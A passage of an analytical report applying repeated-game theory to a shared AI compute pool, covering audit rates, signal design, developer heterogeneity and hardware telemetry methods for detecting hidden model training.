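The size of the penalty now sets the lower limit. At an audit rate of about 6.5 percent, the gap between passing and failing spans the whole range of possible targets, so it can't grow. More patient developers need a smaller gap and so even fewer audits. From about 12 percent upwards, extra audits don't help less patient developers either, because the lowest workable δ has already reached 0.57, the value that required auditing every turn under the old announcements (own calculations).

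With audits at a price of 1, the three arrangements compare as follows at δ = 0.7 (own calculations).

| Arrangement | Turns audited | Total payoff | Total after audit costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only failures announced, no waste | 41% | 10.00 | 9.59 |
| Only failures announced, rota ends at first failure | 10% | 9.91 | 9.80 |
| Audits and results announced, no waste | 6.5% | 10.00 | 9.94 |

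The theorem assumes exactly two signals, so it doesn't cover the last row. Van der Schaar and colleagues say in a footnote to their 2015 version that a richer set of signals may allow more equilibria. Here the third announcement reduces the necessary auditing by a factor of six.

The drawback is that each audit has such a large effect. In the table of targets, a failed audit lowers the developer's next target by more than 5, compared with about 1.2 under the old announcements, and an honest developer fails one audit in twenty. A developer that dislikes risk might prefer frequent small penalties, and one facing a loss this large has more reason to dispute the result or put pressure on the auditor. I therefore expect a real designer to stay well above 6.5 percent, though probably well below 41 percent.

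### Naming the winner

In one example from the 2013 paper, players put effort into winning a prize, but each player's effort gets in the way of the others', so sometimes nobody wins. It is most efficient for one player to try at a time. The designer can't see effort but sees who wins, and can announce either the winner's name or only whether somebody won.

Van der Schaar and colleagues find that, with two players, naming the winner always supports a larger set of efficient outcomes. For some strengths of interference, naming the winner is the only rule that supports any efficient outcomes.

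A numerical example shows why (own calculations throughout). The prize is worth 10 and full effort costs 1. A player trying alone wins 80 percent of the time, so an exclusive turn is worth 7 on average. If both try, each wins 30 percent of the time and gets 2 on average. A player that tries out of turn therefore gains 2 but lowers the chance that anyone wins from 80 to 60 percent.

If the designer announces only whether somebody won, α is 2/0.2 = 10 and each player's floor is 8. That is more than the 7 available to both players together, so efficient sharing is impossible at any δ. If the designer names the winner, it can name the inactive player only when that player has cheated. The players can then alternate and threaten to compete in every later round if the inactive player is ever named. This works for any δ above about 0.77, and sharing never breaks down while both players comply.

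Naming a developer is valuable here because the name can prove cheating. An audit that sometimes flags honest developers can't provide that proof. In larger groups, a name also lets developers punish only the one who probably cheated.

Naming the developer that failed an audit reduces its privacy. Van der Schaar and colleagues leave the designer to weigh this loss against the wider range of equilibria, and don't put a value on it. Being named could hurt an AI developer commercially even if the failure was a false alarm. But in a two-developer pool, withholding the name wouldn't hide who failed, since only one developer was supposed to stay out.

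### Where to set the alarm

The designer often has a reading on a continuous scale and must choose the level at which to raise an alarm. In the packet-server example, the designer announces only whether the delay was above or below a threshold.

The best threshold depends on what the designer wants. Van der Schaar and colleagues simulated three users with an exponent of 1.2 on the packet rate. A small threshold allowed the widest range of divisions, while a large one worked for the least patient users. The researchers say there is no "obviously correct" objective for choosing between them.

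The same conflict can arise in the two-developer cluster. Suppose a single reading of network traffic allows either of these alarms (own calculations).

| Alarm | Bad signal after correct use | Bad signal after cheating | Payoff floor | Lowest workable δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 40% | 80% | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Insensitive | 5% | 60% | 1.73 | 0.61 |

Only the sensitive alarm permits an 8.5–1.5 split, but developers with a δ of 0.62 can meet the conditions only with the insensitive alarm. Larger rewards after good signals have to offset frequent false alarms so that honest developers neither gain nor lose on average, and impatient developers reach the limit on those rewards sooner.

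The differences are small in this example. A designer who wants roughly equal shares could pick either alarm and lose little.

### Is more information better?

Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that making a public signal more informative never shrinks the set of payoffs that players can reach in a perfect public equilibrium at the same δ. One signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first could produce the second. Players with the more informative signal can still reach every payoff available with the less informative one because, given some shared source of randomness, such as a public coin toss, they could agree to add the noise themselves.

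Apart from their cost, more audits are at least as good as fewer, because ignoring half of all failed audits at random has the same effect as doing half as many audits. Announcing "passed", "failed" or "not audited" is at least as good as announcing only whether a developer failed an audit, because the developers could agree to treat "passed" and "not audited" alike.

Many other choices can't be ranked in this way. Adding noise to the sensitive alarm can't turn it into the insensitive one, or the reverse (own calculation). Van der Schaar and colleagues make the same point about the server's higher and lower delay thresholds, which can't be ranked by how much information they carry. Announcing three levels of traffic would be at least as good as either alarm alone, because the developers could work out both alarms from the announced level.

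A designer with a fixed budget must also choose between frequent superficial checks and occasional thorough ones. *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) compares a signal that arrives every turn with a more accurate one that arrives only in some turns. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a bad signal can end cooperation for both.

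Suppose a player who defects alone gains 1. The frequent signal is wrong 20 percent of the time, while the occasional one is wrong 10 percent of the time but arrives in only half the turns. Players can sustain cooperation with the frequent signal if their discount factor δ is at least 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the occasional one. But patient players can get 0.88 each with the occasional signal and no more than 0.67 with the frequent one. I calculated these figures from their formulas.

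Kim and Obara prove that this pattern holds generally for very patient players. They can wait for an accurate signal and ignore the turns without one, so only the signal's accuracy when it arrives matters. Impatient players can't wait, so AI developers in a race might do better sharing a pool with frequent rough checks, at least if the punishments hit everybody. In the cluster, punishments only move turns around, and rare audits did well even at δ = 0.7.

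### When information helps the cheater

Kandori's theorem covers only strategies based on public signals. Players can sometimes do better by randomising their actions and remembering what they did, since their own past actions help them interpret the signal. In 2006, Kandori and Ichiro Obara published an example in which players using such strategies could cooperate more when the public signal became less sensitive to their hidden actions. They called this an observability paradox. The example shows only that this can happen, so I wouldn't base the design of an audit on it.

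Private information is a more practical worry. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) ask why some real cartels took trouble to hide their members' sales from one another. Members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its own sales, so that everyone learned only the total. Other cartels sent their figures to an intermediary, which returned only aggregate statistics. Antitrust compliance is an unlikely explanation, since these firms were already breaking the law.

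Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of giving firms in a cartel more information. More information makes cheating easier to detect and helps the cartel adjust its prices to the market, but it also works against the cartel by helping a firm choose when and where to cheat.

In the main theorem, each firm has a home market where its costs are lowest, and the most profitable agreement is for every firm to sell only in its home market. A firm always notices an intruder there, and it needs no information about other markets to set its own price. Extra information about the other firms therefore can't improve detection or pricing, and can only show a firm which of their markets are worth invading. Under these assumptions, better information never lowers the patience needed to sustain the agreement, and under some further technical conditions it strictly raises the patience needed.

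In one of the paper's examples, ten firms each have a home market with high or low demand. If demand stays the same from one period to the next 90 percent of the time, a firm that sees only total industry sales can gain about 10.4 by invading the other markets at the best moment. A firm that sees every firm's prices and sales can gain about 12.7, or 21 percent more (own calculations from the paper's formulas, with the cost and demand values from its illustration).

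Kandori's argument doesn't apply here because firms could agree to ignore a detailed public report, but no agreement can stop a firm from using what it privately knows to plan how to cheat. If intruders are sometimes hard to notice, the information has benefits as well as drawbacks, and Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which an intermediate amount is best. In another example, where information about foreign markets also helps firms set their home prices, more patient firms should share more of it.

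A compute pool could make this mistake by publishing a forecast of its load. With the noisy signal from the earlier examples, suppose an intruder gains 1.8 in quiet weeks and 0.2 in busy ones, with equal probability. If the inactive developer can't tell which kind of week it is, it expects to gain 1 by intruding, and the lowest workable δ is 0.66, as before. If it sees the forecast and the penalty is the same every week, the penalty has to deter intruding for a gain of 1.8, and the required δ rises to 0.85 (own calculations).

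The designer could fix this by making penalties larger in quiet weeks, but then the public record would have to show which weeks were quiet. Releasing the load figures after the turn would be simpler, provided they don't help predict the next one.

### When the players pay for the watching

Members of a pool without a designer would have to check on one another. But if everyone expects the inactive developer to comply, checking on it seems pointless, and if nobody checks, it won't comply.

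Eiichi Miyagawa, Yasuyuki Miyahara and Tadashi Sekiguchi studied players who can observe each other's actions accurately, but only at a cost. They proved in 2008 that a folk theorem still holds under a standard technical condition, however large that cost is. Sufficiently patient players need to observe each other only occasionally, which keeps the average cost low. Like the other folk theorems, this one doesn't specify how patient the players must be.

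In the cluster, the active developer would audit too rarely or too often if the choice were left to it. When the designer audits 41 percent of turns and announces only failures, a failed audit is worth about 2.9 to the active developer, because it gains future turns. An audit of an honest rival fails 5 percent of the time, so it is worth about 0.14 on average (own calculations). The active developer would therefore never pay 1 for an audit. If audits cost less than 0.14, it would want one every turn, hoping for a false alarm. An outside auditor with a fixed random schedule avoids both problems.

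Another approach doesn't rely on repeated interaction and checks claims instead of behaviour. *Sharing with Frictions* (Bobbio, Berry and colleagues, 2025) studies radio spectrum that is reserved for institutions such as defence agencies and scientific bodies but that commercial users also want. The commercial user can't pay the incumbent institution, partly because payments could distort its public mission. Instead, in the paper's model, the incumbent reports to a regulator how much harm sharing would do, and checking the report is costly.

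In a simple version (own calculation), suppose an incumbent gets 10 from exclusive use and would get 7 if it shared. It can keep exclusive use by falsely claiming that sharing would ruin its work, but if the regulator catches the lie, it loses access and gets 0. When the regulator inspects a share x of such claims, lying brings 10 × (1 − x) on average, so x has to be at least 30 percent for lying to bring no more than the 7 from sharing. The incumbent's patience doesn't matter, but the worst penalty is the loss of this one allocation, whereas a rota can also take away future turns.

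Inspecting claims is a suitable way to find out who needs the pool most. The audits were meant to check whether a developer keeps its promise once the allocation is settled, and inspecting claims doesn't reveal that.

### Collecting evidence over many turns

All the schemes so far react to each turn separately, but in practice enforcers often wait for a pattern. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions when the whole record is hard to explain by natural causes.

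In the model, players agree to choose their actions at random with set probabilities. Everyone sees which actions the others take, but not the probabilities used to choose them. A player who agreed to choose each of two actions half the time can therefore favour the more profitable one, and the others can't detect this from any single turn.

After every turn, the players test whether each player is following the agreed action frequencies. They divide the probability of each action under the player's own past frequencies by its probability under the agreed ones, and multiply these ratios together over all turns so far. If a player complies, their product is unlikely ever to become large. With two players, punishing a player when their product reaches 40 keeps the chance of ever punishing anyone wrongly below 5 percent, however long the game lasts.

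That is a much stronger guarantee than the audits gave, but the test is slow. If a player should choose an action half the time but chooses it 70 percent of the time, the test needs at least about 45 turns to catch it (own calculation). Capitaine and colleagues show that the required patience grows with this delay. Very roughly, if a δ of 0.5 would be enough with immediate detection, a delay of 45 turns requires a δ of about 0.985 (own calculation). Detection is also guaranteed only for players who cheat in the same way every turn.

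The proposed method for dealing with players who vary their cheating divides the game into batches and tests each one separately. Longer batches produce fewer false alarms but give players more time to profit from cheating before the test. The bounds given for this method are too loose to choose a batch length for a real pool. For example, with two players, two actions each and a tolerated deviation of 0.1 from the agreed frequencies, the bound on false alarms falls to 5 percent only after about 1,000 turns (own calculation).

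Batches have a similar weakness in the cluster. Suppose the same developer should stay out for ten turns, and the noisy signal again gives a bad reading 10 percent of the time when it stays out and 50 percent when it intrudes. If the designer announces a violation only when at least four of the ten readings are bad, a developer that always stays out has about a 1 percent chance of triggering the announcement, and one that intrudes every turn has an 83 percent chance. But a single intrusion raises the chance by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 40 when the designer announces every reading (own calculations). To deter one intrusion, the penalty for a bad batch would therefore have to be more than twenty times the penalty for a bad reading announced on its own.

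The algorithm of van der Schaar and colleagues already accumulates evidence gradually, so nobody has to decide when it is strong enough. Each bad signal slightly lowers the inactive developer's target. A persistent cheater's target therefore keeps falling, while an honest developer loses only part of a turn from one unlucky reading.

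## What changes when developers differ in stakes, patience or ease of checking?

Developers most tempted to cheat, or hardest to check, need the most auditing. They also need the most turns, because a developer complies only if it has enough to lose. One such developer can need so many turns that efficient sharing becomes impossible for everyone. The audit calculations so far were for two identical developers, where this problem doesn't arise.

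### Every developer needs a minimum share

Suppose a turn alone on the cluster is worth 10 to A and 4 to B, and each still gains 1 by intruding on the other's turn. "Efficient" now means that neither developer can do better without the other doing worse. It doesn't mean the highest total payoff, which would require giving A every turn. B would have no reason to respect that arrangement.

The theorem's weights, 1/10 for A and 1/4 for B, make an exclusive turn count as 1 whoever has it. A developer gets nothing while it stays out, so its weighted payoff is simply its share of turns, with earlier turns counting for more. Dividing the payoff floor by the value of a turn gives the smallest share that will keep a developer honest:

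minimum share = (g / V) × (1 − f) / (d − f)

where g is the developer's gain from cheating, V is its value of exclusive use, and f and d are the probabilities of a bad signal when it stays out and when it cheats. The minimum shares of all the developers must add up to less than 1 (own calculation from the payoff floors).

With the noisy signal from earlier (f = 0.1, d = 0.5), A needs at least 22.5 percent of turns and B at least 56 percent. That leaves 21 percent to divide freely. The lowest δ that works is 0.84, compared with 0.66 when both developers valued a turn at 10. If a turn were worth less than about 2.9 to B, the two minimum shares would add up to more than 100 percent (own calculations).

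The number of turns is limited, and B needs most of them. B values each turn so little that it takes many to outweigh a gain of 1. A and B therefore can't split the turns equally, even though that looks fair, and the developer that values the cluster less must get more of it.

With two developers, no efficient equilibrium exists if the budget is exceeded. With three or more, each developer's minimum share is the largest share it needs during any other developer's turn, and exceeding the budget rules out only the kind of equilibrium that the theorem constructs.

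### Who should face more audits?

Replace the noisy signal with random audits, and suppose the designer announces only failures. Call the gap between an audit's detection rate and its false-alarm rate its effectiveness, e. If the designer audits a share s of the turns in which a developer should stay out, and false alarms are rare, that developer's minimum share is roughly

(g / V) / (e × s)

Doubling the audits halves the minimum share, so the first few audits free up far more of the budget than later ones. A designer who wants to spend as little as possible should audit until an extra dollar frees the same amount of budget whichever developer it goes to. If an audit costs c, an extra dollar frees (g/V)/(e × c × s²). Setting this equal across developers makes s proportional to

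√[(g / V) / (e × c)]

A developer should face twice as many audits as another if it is four times as tempted, or if audits of it are only a quarter as effective (own calculation). Auditing a developer more when audits of it work less well is worthwhile because that developer uses so much of the budget.

Suppose audits have an effectiveness of 0.85 for A and 0.4 for B, and cost the same for both. The table shows the minimum auditing needed when developers are very patient (own calculations).

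| | Equal auditing | Square-root rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit rate for A when it should stay out | 74% | 39% |
| Audit rate for B when it should stay out | 74% | 90% |
| Turns for A and B | 16% and 84% | 30% and 70% |
| Average payoff of A | 1.58 | 3.03 |
| Average payoff of B | 3.37 | 2.79 |
| Audits per turn | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The two audit rates add up to 13 percent less under the square-root rule. The actual saving is larger, 27 percent, because the designer audits B only during A's turns, and A has fewer of those.

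Less patient developers need somewhat more auditing. At δ = 0.95, the audit rates under the square-root rule rise to 41 percent for A and 95 percent for B. At δ = 0.9, the rule would put B's rate above 100 percent, so the best the designer can do is audit B every time and A 45 percent of the time. Below a δ of about 0.80, even auditing everything isn't enough (own calculations).

As with identical developers, it helps to announce which turns were audited. The minimum shares then stay at their full-audit levels, 12 percent for A and 62.5 percent for B, however rare the audits are. At δ = 0.9, audit rates of about 5 percent for A and 27 percent for B are enough (own calculations). These rates are proportional to temptation divided by effectiveness, without the square root, because each developer now needs just enough audits to keep its penalty within the range of possible targets. The theorem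 doesn't cover this case, and a single audit of B could move B's share from one end of its possible range to the other.

### Would B accept closer scrutiny?

B has good reason to object to the square-root rule, which lowers its average from 3.37 under equal auditing to 2.79. B benefits from being hard to check because the designer has to promise it more turns. A gains 1.44 from the change and B loses 0.58, so both would be better off if A paid B 1 per turn to accept it (own calculations).

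Compensating B with turns works much less well. A loses 10 for each turn it hands over, and B gains only 4. The minimum audit rates also leave no spare turns to hand over. If the designer audited every turn, about a quarter of turns would be free to allocate, enough to give B back the 84 percent it had under equal auditing. But A would then be no better off than before, and somebody would have to pay for the extra audits (own calculations).

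B might also worry about being framed, because an active developer gains when the inactive one fails an audit. The gain is large when the inactive developer is hard to deter. Under the square-root rule, A gains almost 7 in units of current payoff if B fails, while B gains only about 1.2 if A fails. If A could raise B's chance of failing by ten percentage points while losing less than 0.70 itself, it would do so, and the efficient equilibrium would break down (own calculations).

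Both developers still do better than with no arrangement, under which both would use the cluster every turn and get 1 each. More generally, van der Schaar and colleagues show that the floor is never below the payoff a player could secure even if everyone else acted against it. But their model doesn't let anyone leave, and a real developer might be able to rent compute elsewhere.

If a developer might leave the pool, the designer can raise that developer's floor, since the theorem also works with floors above the minimum. Suppose B could leave at any time and get 3 per turn elsewhere. Its continuation payoff must then never fall below 3, which requires giving B at least 75 percent of the turns. The designer can reduce its audits of B from 90 to 83 percent, because threatening B with anything worse than 3 would only make it leave. A's audit rate has to rise from 39 to 47 percent because A is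 left with at most a quarter of the turns. If B could get more than about 3.5 elsewhere, no efficient arrangement would keep it in the pool (own calculations).

A might not want to keep sharing the cluster. If B left and stayed off it, A could use it every turn and get 10. A has a reason to share only if B contributed something, such as hardware, or could still interfere after leaving.

### When one member spoils the pool

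Suppose a third developer, C, is identical to A, and audits of B have an effectiveness of only 0.3. Even if the designer audits every turn, B needs at least 83 percent of turns and A and C need 12 percent each, or 107 percent in total. The theorem's method then fails for all three, even though A and C are easy to check. Without B, A and C would need only 24 percent of turns between them. They could share efficiently at any δ above about 0.57 with full auditing, or with audits of about a quarter of turns if they were very patient (own calculations).

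Excluding B works only if it keeps B off the cluster. An operator that can lock B out completely may not need audits to enforce the rota, though refusing an account is simpler than policing every turn. If the rule is a promise not to train on outside compute during another member's turn, exclusion makes the problem worse, because B could keep training elsewhere and would no longer have any turns to lose.

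Making B easier to check may be the better option. If the effectiveness of its audits rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the three minimum shares would total 86 percent, and the pool would work again if its members were patient enough (own calculation).

So far, B has cheated only when it gained from it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, studied groups in which some members might defect whatever the consequences. They proved that if each player has some small independent chance of being such a "bad apple", cooperation is impossible in a large, anonymous population playing the prisoner's dilemma with random partners.

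The result holds even if everyone sees every action, so poor monitoring isn't the cause. If the ordinary members cooperated, the bad apples would do better than the ordinary members. An ordinary member could then gain by acting like a bad apple, because in a large group one more bad apple would barely change how everyone else behaved.

*Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) extends this to groups whose members can reward and punish one another individually. Cooperation depends on whether the group can hold a defector's payoff below the average. In large groups, voluntary contributions to a public good fail even if contributors can receive rewards, but they can succeed if the group can fine non-contributors without their consent.

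The simple cluster is vulnerable to the same problem. A developer that always uses the cluster never gets less than one that stays out, so the others can't hold it below the average by anything they do on the cluster (own inference). A lockout or a compulsory fine would change that. These results are for very large groups, but in a pool of three or four, one developer's behaviour makes a big difference.

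A designer must identify the offender before fining or excluding anyone. Van der Schaar and colleagues point out that punishments can be more severe if they fall only on the player who deviated. Identifying the offender also keeps C from losing turns whenever B fails an audit.

Naming the flagged developer would not by itself make the pool of three workable. If the audits of different developers are independent, C's minimum share is the same with or without names (own calculation). Without names, false alarms about B make the announcement a weaker sign that C cheated, but they also make C's reward for a clean report rarer in exactly the same proportion. Naming makes an overcommitted pool workable only if it triggers a further consequence, such as a fine or a lockout.

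### Trading early turns for later ones

In the theorem, every developer has the same δ, but a start-up that may run out of money within a year will probably discount the future more than a large company does.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that two players who differ in patience can both gain by trading payoffs over time, with the impatient one taking its rewards early and the patient one waiting. They also showed that some of these trades can't be sustained, however patient the players are, even though each player would get more overall than it could secure alone.

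The original cluster, where exclusive use is worth 10 to each developer, illustrates both results. Suppose one developer has a δ of 0.6 and the other 0.9 (own calculations).

| Schedule | Impatient developer | Patient developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict alternation, impatient developer first | 6.25 | 4.74 |
| Impatient developer has the first two turns, patient developer has all the rest | 6.40 | 8.10 |
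| Impatient developer has the first two turns, then every third turn | 7.06 | 5.68 |

Each payoff is an average at the developer's own δ, so the two can add up to more than 10. The second schedule fails, although it looks best, because the impatient developer has nothing more to expect after its two turns and so has no reason to stay off the cluster. The third schedule keeps giving it turns. If everyone can see who used the cluster, the threat of permanent joint use is enough to sustain the third schedule, and both developers do better than under alternation.

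With the noisy signal, the third schedule fails as well. When the impatient developer has just finished a turn and must sit out two, it expects an average of 1.84, which is below its payoff floor of 2.25. Unequal patience doesn't change the floor, because its calculation uses only the developer's own δ, which cancels out (own calculation). Poor monitoring therefore limits how much of the later payoff an impatient developer can agree to give up.

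A longer horizon makes more such trades possible. Fujishige and Chen (2013) prove that the range of feasible payoffs generally grows with the time horizon. If any member could leave the pool at short notice, some of this benefit would be lost, and a patient developer would be unwise to give up its early turns.

People seem to find these trades without much difficulty. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023), 204 participants played a repeated game in pairs. If a pair coordinated, one player got 6 points and the other got 1. If they didn't, both got nothing. The experimenters varied players' patience by giving them different chances of continuing after each round. The players could chat before each game.

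When both players had a 90 percent chance of continuing, they took turns in 91 percent of games. When one had a 90 percent chance and the other 30 percent, they made a trade in 93 percent of games. The impatient player got the high payoff first, usually for two or three rounds, and the patient player got it from then on. Even a small difference in patience, 40 percent against 30, helped players agree on who should go first.

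The patient players' trust was easier to justify than it would be in a compute pool. A player who broke the agreement in a later round would have got 0 instead of 1, so the impatient player had no reason to break it. The players also saw every action.

### Unequal patience when signals are noisy

Shifting future payoff from one developer to another after a bad signal is more complicated when their patience differs. Moving one unit of continuation payoff from B to A lowers B's payoff today by B's δ and raises A's by A's δ, which are no longer equal. Each developer would also value the same schedule differently, so targets calculated at a single δ no longer describe what everyone expects.

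*Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs* (Sugaya, 2015) covers players who differ in patience but are all very patient. Every player's discount factor δ approaches 1 while their relative patience stays fixed, so one player might always discount twice as heavily as another. Under the same conditions on signals as in the 1994 folk theorem, the players can get arbitrarily close to any payoffs that always leave each player at least what it could secure alone, including payoffs that depend on trades over time.

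Sugaya's result is encouraging in principle but of little use for setting an audit rate. A signal that is only "good" or "bad" can't meet the result's conditions, and Sugaya gives no minimum δ. The theorem of van der Schaar and colleagues seems to have no counterpart for two signals and developers who are impatient to different degrees.

Studies of cartels give more usable numbers, though they assume that firms can see cheating. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) models firms that sell the same product and can agree on both a price and a division of the market. Collusion is possible if and only if their average discount factor δ is above (n − 1)/n, which is also the bound for n equally patient developers splitting a pool equally.

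The reason is that each firm needs a minimum share, as in the budget of turns. A firm that undercuts the cartel takes the whole market once and then gets nothing, so it complies only if its share is at least 1 − δ. Two firms with δ of 0.9 and 0.3 need at least 10 and 70 percent of the market, which leaves 20 percent to spare (own calculation). The patient firm gives up market share to keep the impatient one in the cartel.

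*Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) derives a path on which the less patient firms start with the largest share and gradually hand it over to the more patient ones. This is the trade that Lehrer and Pauzner described, spread over many periods.

Without that flexibility, differences in patience do harm. *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation* (Haag and Lagunoff, 2002) studies groups in which each member chooses a level of cooperation and keeps to it in every period. It shows that spreading out the members' discount factors around the same average generally lowers the most cooperation the group can achieve. For example, suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If both have a discount factor of 0.5, they can cooperate fully. If their discount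 factors are 0.3 and 0.7, their cooperation levels can average at most 80 percent (own calculation from the paper's formula).

A fixed rota that gives everyone the same share throughout would probably have the same problem. If the members of a pool differ a lot in patience, the impatient ones should go first, but the schedule should still leave them enough later turns that the prospect of losing those turns deters them from breaking the rules.

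### When only the developer knows its stakes

To apply the square-root rule, the designer must know how much each developer gains from cheating and how much it values a turn. The designer can't observe either directly, and developers would have a reason to lie if asked.

Suppose B claims that a turn is worth 3 to it when the true value is 4. B then appears harder to deter, so the designer audits it every time and promises it 83 percent of turns instead of 70. B's true payoff rises from 2.79 to 3.33. A is left with fewer turns, so the designer has to raise A's audit rate from 39 to 71 percent.

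Charging each developer for its own audits would make this lie even more attractive. When B lies, it has to stay out less often, so the number of audits it faces per turn falls from 0.27 to 0.17, while A's more than doubles (own calculations). The token schemes described earlier do not prevent the lie either, because they limit repeated exaggeration, and B needs to understate its value only once, when the designer sets the rules.

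A developer that intends to cheat would instead lie to appear more trustworthy than it is. *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion* (2023) models two firms whose discount factors are private. Market conditions vary at random between two states. A patient firm colludes in both, an impatient firm in neither, and a mildly patient firm in only one. The mildly patient firm has an incentive to pass for a patient one so that it can profit from cheating in the other state. As a result, a strong belief that the other firm is patient can delay or prevent collusion.

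The designer could ignore what developers say and plan for the worst plausible case, but this works only if the most a developer could gain by cheating is small enough. In the example with A and B, B needs 62.5 percent of turns under full auditing if it gains 1 by cheating, and 88 percent if it gains 1.4. A needs the other 12 percent, so no audit rate is safe if the designer can't rule out a gain above about 1.4 (own calculation).

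Market prices can partly verify how much a developer says a turn is worth to it. A developer that pays 4 for comparable capacity elsewhere cannot credibly claim that a turn is worth only 3. The gain from cheating has no market price, and it may change whenever a rival releases a new model.

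## Who could run the monitoring, what could they observe, and who would gain?

The company that owns the machines can usually monitor them most easily, but it may also be a rival of the developers it monitors. Tools tested in 2026 detect AI training with few errors, but detecting that a developer used a pool out of turn is a different task, so the tools' error rates can't replace the ones assumed in the earlier calculations. Even accurate, honest monitoring would make the outcome efficient only for the pool's members, and their customers could be worse off as a result.

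### What a cloud provider already records

Companies that rent out computing power keep detailed records for their own business. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers already record the type of chips a customer has, how they are connected, the chip-hours used, the power drawn and the network traffic. For a pool on rented machines, these records show who used the machines and when, which is the main thing a rota needs to track. Using them adds little cost because providers already keep them, and the provider can read them while a job is running.

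Misattributed accounts would cause more errors than faulty metering, since a developer might use an account in another company's name. The detection rate therefore depends on how well the provider knows its customers, which a designer would have to measure separately from the accuracy of the billing system.

Usage records are least useful where a pool most needs monitoring. On rented machines, the scheduler can usually enforce turns without them, while on a developer's own machines, the developer being monitored keeps the records. To check a promise not to train on outside compute, the designer has to find out what chips outside the pool are doing.

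### Recognising training from power readings

Training a model loads a chip differently from inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of GPU. They built a classifier to separate training from everything else, using nine readings that Nvidia chips provide about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use.

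The classifier detected 98.9 percent of training from 30 seconds of readings and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. It did almost as well with five seconds. Collecting the readings doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas the detailed profiling software used in some other proposals makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

On rented machines, the provider can collect these readings itself. A developer that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings, so it could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such chips would need tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel for sending them and a protected copy of the monitoring software.

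An outsider can measure the current in a chip's power cable instead of relying on the chip's own figures. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cable of one Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy using five-second recordings. The method needs physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent on-site inspector, so it is much more intrusive than reading a counter.

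Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but trained the monitor only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had suggested this approach as feasible with existing technology. The permitted work was inference and idling, roughly what a developer could still do after promising not to train.

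Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of stretches in which the chip was generating text and 0.1 percent of idle ones. These results come from a single GPU running one small model, and they depend on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. A bad recording can keep the monitor from detecting hidden training, with no outward sign that anything is wrong. The designer would need someone to witness the recording, and would later need to run some known training to check that the monitor still reacts.

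A single meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging data, and this rhythm shows up in the data centre's total power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm that needs only two power readings a second. The paper tests the detector on simulated data. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger it falsely.

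| Instrument | Training caught | False alarms | Time needed | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip's own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.9% | 3.06% | 30 seconds | Nine GPU types |
| Probe on a power cable (Kimpson) | at least 99.9% | 0.1–0.6% | 3 seconds (median) | One GPU |
| Data-centre power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | at least 96% | 1% | 5 minutes | Simulated data |

The meter's figures are for an operator that makes no attempt to hide its training.

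### From seconds to turns

The theorem depends on the probability of a bad signal per turn, and a turn may last weeks. In a 30-day turn, a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent per half-minute would produce about 2,600 false alarms per chip (own calculation). Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate there would still be about 80 per chip (own calculation). The designer therefore can't announce "bad" after every alarm.

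The monitor could announce "bad" only when the share of flagged readings is unusually high. This would work very well if errors were independent. A developer that trained 1 percent of the time would raise the flagged share from 3.06 to about 4.02 percent, while chance would typically move it by only 0.06 percentage points (own calculation). But errors probably cluster. If the classifier mislabels one kind of honest job as training, a developer that runs that job all month will be flagged all month. The published rates don't show how often that would happen.

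The power-meter study comes closest to giving a rate for a whole turn. Kimpson and colleagues combined five-minute readings into one running test, much as the anti-doping example did with blood values. The test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to about 0.1 percent. It caught 87 percent of runs within a day against the most effective hiding method they found. If those rates held for real turns, two developers could share the cluster from the earlier examples at a δ of 0.565, barely above the 0.556 that near-perfect monitoring requires (own calculation).

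If the classifier's rates of 98.9 and 3.06 percent applied to whole turns, the threshold would be 0.56 for two developers and 0.89 for five, again almost the same as with a near-perfect signal. Better detectors would therefore hardly help when training is undisguised.

When training was disguised, detection fell to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests. With that detection rate and the same false-alarm rate, two developers would need a δ of 0.66, four would need 0.99, and the theorem's conditions would not hold for five (own calculations).

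However, the disguise methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. If hiding halved what a cheater gained, five developers could share at a δ of 0.91 even with 43 percent detection (own calculation). A designer should therefore measure how much a cheater still gains after hiding, as well as how often the detector catches cheating.

The power meter can still miss small jobs, because its detector treats training runs that each use about 1 percent of the computing power as normal background. The temptation-to-detection ratio depends on the worst case, so a missed small job could determine the payoff floor.

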